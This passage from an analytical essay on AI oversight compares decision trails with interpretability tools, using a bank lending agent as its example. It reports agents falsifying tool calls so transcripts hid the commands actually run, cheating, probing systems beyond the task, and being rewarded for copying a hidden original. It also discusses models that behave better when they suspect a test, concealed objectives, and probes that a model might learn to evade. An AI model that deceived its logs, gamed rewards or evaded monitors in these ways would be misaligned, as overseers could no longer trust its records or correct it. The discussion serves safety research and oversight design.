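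The reasoning text also exposed false entries in the activity record. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent's reasoning confirmed that it had expected the substitution. Agents showed much less interest in disguising their reasoning.

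METR found only small and obvious tests of this kind, but can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in transcripts OpenAI itself supplied. A decision trail should therefore take its record of an action from the system that carried it out, and the agent should not be able to tamper with that system.

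The agents' actions and reasoning in July could not show how they came to behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants incident investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Both questions were outside the scope of METR's own investigation. OpenAI examined the first question by searching the reasoning text, actions and outputs from earlier training runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training progressed. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the hidden original, and training rewarded it for the result.

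This evidence doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. OpenAI made substantial progress towards identifying a cause from records, and presented no analysis of activations. But these were training records, which no deployer has, and a bank with a perfect decision trail would have learned none of this from it.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitor of reasoning text would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but the company made that judgement afterwards, about its own system. Ordinary activity monitoring had already sent alerts to its staff. On 27 June they traced unusual network scanning to an earlier run of the same evaluation and to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A better signal might have changed their minds. The new rule that staff should pause the activity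 if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes may matter as much as the monitor.

### When the agent has read the right policy

The strongest case for examining model internals is that even a perfect decision trail may not explain a decision. Suppose the bank's agent retrieves version 4 of the lending policy, with its £5,000 threshold, and still raises the customer's limit to £6,000 without approval. The trail proves the breach because it shows the correct rule, the agent's action and that no officer approved it. It doesn't show why the agent broke the rule or how likely it is to do so again.

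The model may have missed the clause in a long document, in which case the bank could shorten the document. It may have treated the customer's request as more important than the policy, and clearer instructions might correct that. Or training may have taught it to finish tasks even when doing so breaks a rule. The bank would then be unwise to keep using the model for this work, however carefully it rewrote the instructions.

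The bank can learn something about recurrence without knowing the cause. If the agent skips the approval in 6 of 200 reruns, the bank has a problem in about 3% of such cases, and it may need no more than that to suspend the agent. Reruns predict live behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in both, however. Imagine a model that skips the approval 2% of the time when it takes a case to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of reruns, the chance of seeing no breach in 300 reruns is

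$$(1 - 0.1 \times 0.02)^{300} \approx 55\%$$

A model that never identified a run as a possible test would produce 300 clean runs only about 0.2% of the time. This model would do so more often than not, giving the bank the same clean result as a safe model.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that, in some cases, the model misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed activation patterns associated with recognising a test. An ordinary log of the tests would not have revealed this, because it would have recorded only the better behaviour.

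Hidden objectives raise a similar difficulty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases in the systems that grade models, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim then tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only a customer's access, failed. The lens that Gurnee and colleagues later developed revealed signs of a similar aim.

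The general argument for examining model internals is serious, because a decision trail records only what a model did in the situations that arose. A model with a hidden aim could leave a clean trail for years if nothing gave it a reason to act differently. Recording more fields would not distinguish it from a sound model, because both would have taken the same actions, but the two models' activations may still differ.

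This evidence has weaknesses too. The three successful teams had training data as well as weights, and they used several methods, so the experiment doesn't show how much the internals contributed. Researchers had also deliberately put the objective in the model, and one that arose by accident might be less distinct. Suppressing a pattern of activation can disturb other things in the model. Current tools capture only part of what a network computes, so failing to find a problem with them is weak evidence that there isn't one.

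Practitioners can also reply that an approval check in the account system would stop the breach whatever the model's aims. They are right about this rule, but the reply is weaker where the bank wants the agent to use discretion. If an agent decides which struggling customers to contact first and what to offer them, no exact rule separates bad choices from good ones. The bank then has to rely partly on the model's dispositions, so it needs evidence about them.

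### Activation probes as live monitors

Another objection to using model internals is that examining them takes specialists and time, while oversight has to keep up with thousands of runs. Activation probes weaken this objection because they can score a run as it happens. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect attempts to use the model for cyberattacks.

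They found that existing designs did badly when they moved from short inputs to long ones. For example, suppose a probe scores every token and averages the scores. Fifty suspicious tokens make up 10% of a 500-token prompt but only 0.05% of a 100,000-token one, so the average hardly moves. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but then one stray token among 100,000 can trigger an alert. The team designed better ways of combining the scores, and found that the probes also needed varied training examples to cope with long conversations and attempts to evade them. Pairing a probe with a language model that judged the text gave the best accuracy at low cost.

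These findings informed Google's use of probes in the user-facing versions of Gemini. Internals have thus become a form of telemetry. The provider computes a score from activations that the model produces anyway, and could send that score to a customer without revealing the activations or the weights. A bank could store the score in a trace next to the token count, which considerably weakens the premise about access.

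The bank would still have to know what the score measured. A probe works on the activations of the model it was built for, so the trail should record the versions of the probe and the model, along with the alert threshold. Otherwise, a change of model could make the scores meaningless without anyone noticing.

A probe for cyberattacks would not help with the missing approval either. The bank would want a probe that detects when an agent knowingly breaks a rule it has read. To train one, the provider would need examples of models knowingly breaking rules, which are much harder to label confidently than requests for help with an attack. The provider could instruct a model to break rules and train the probe on the resulting activations, but these may differ from the activations of a model that breaks a rule unprompted.

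Using the probe's score in training creates a further risk. A model rewarded for low scores might learn to stop breaking rules, or it might learn to represent rule-breaking in a form the probe doesn't detect. The score would fall in both cases, but the provider could keep some probes out of training to check which had happened.

A probe's alert is also of little use without a decision trail. It might indicate that something like a deliberate breach occurred at 14:02, but the lending officer would need the trail to identify the customer, limit and rule involved and to correct the account.

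The trail can also help the provider examine the model's internals later. Rerunning the agent means it makes new choices. But if the trail contains the exact text that went into the model and everything the model wrote, the provider can feed that text through the same version of the model without generating new tokens. Apart from small numerical differences, the network should compute the same activations as it did originally. The provider could then apply a probe or a lens to the original decision months later, even if the tool did not exist at the time. This requires the provider to keep the old model and a record of the full text, including any reasoning, which the default settings for traces leave out.
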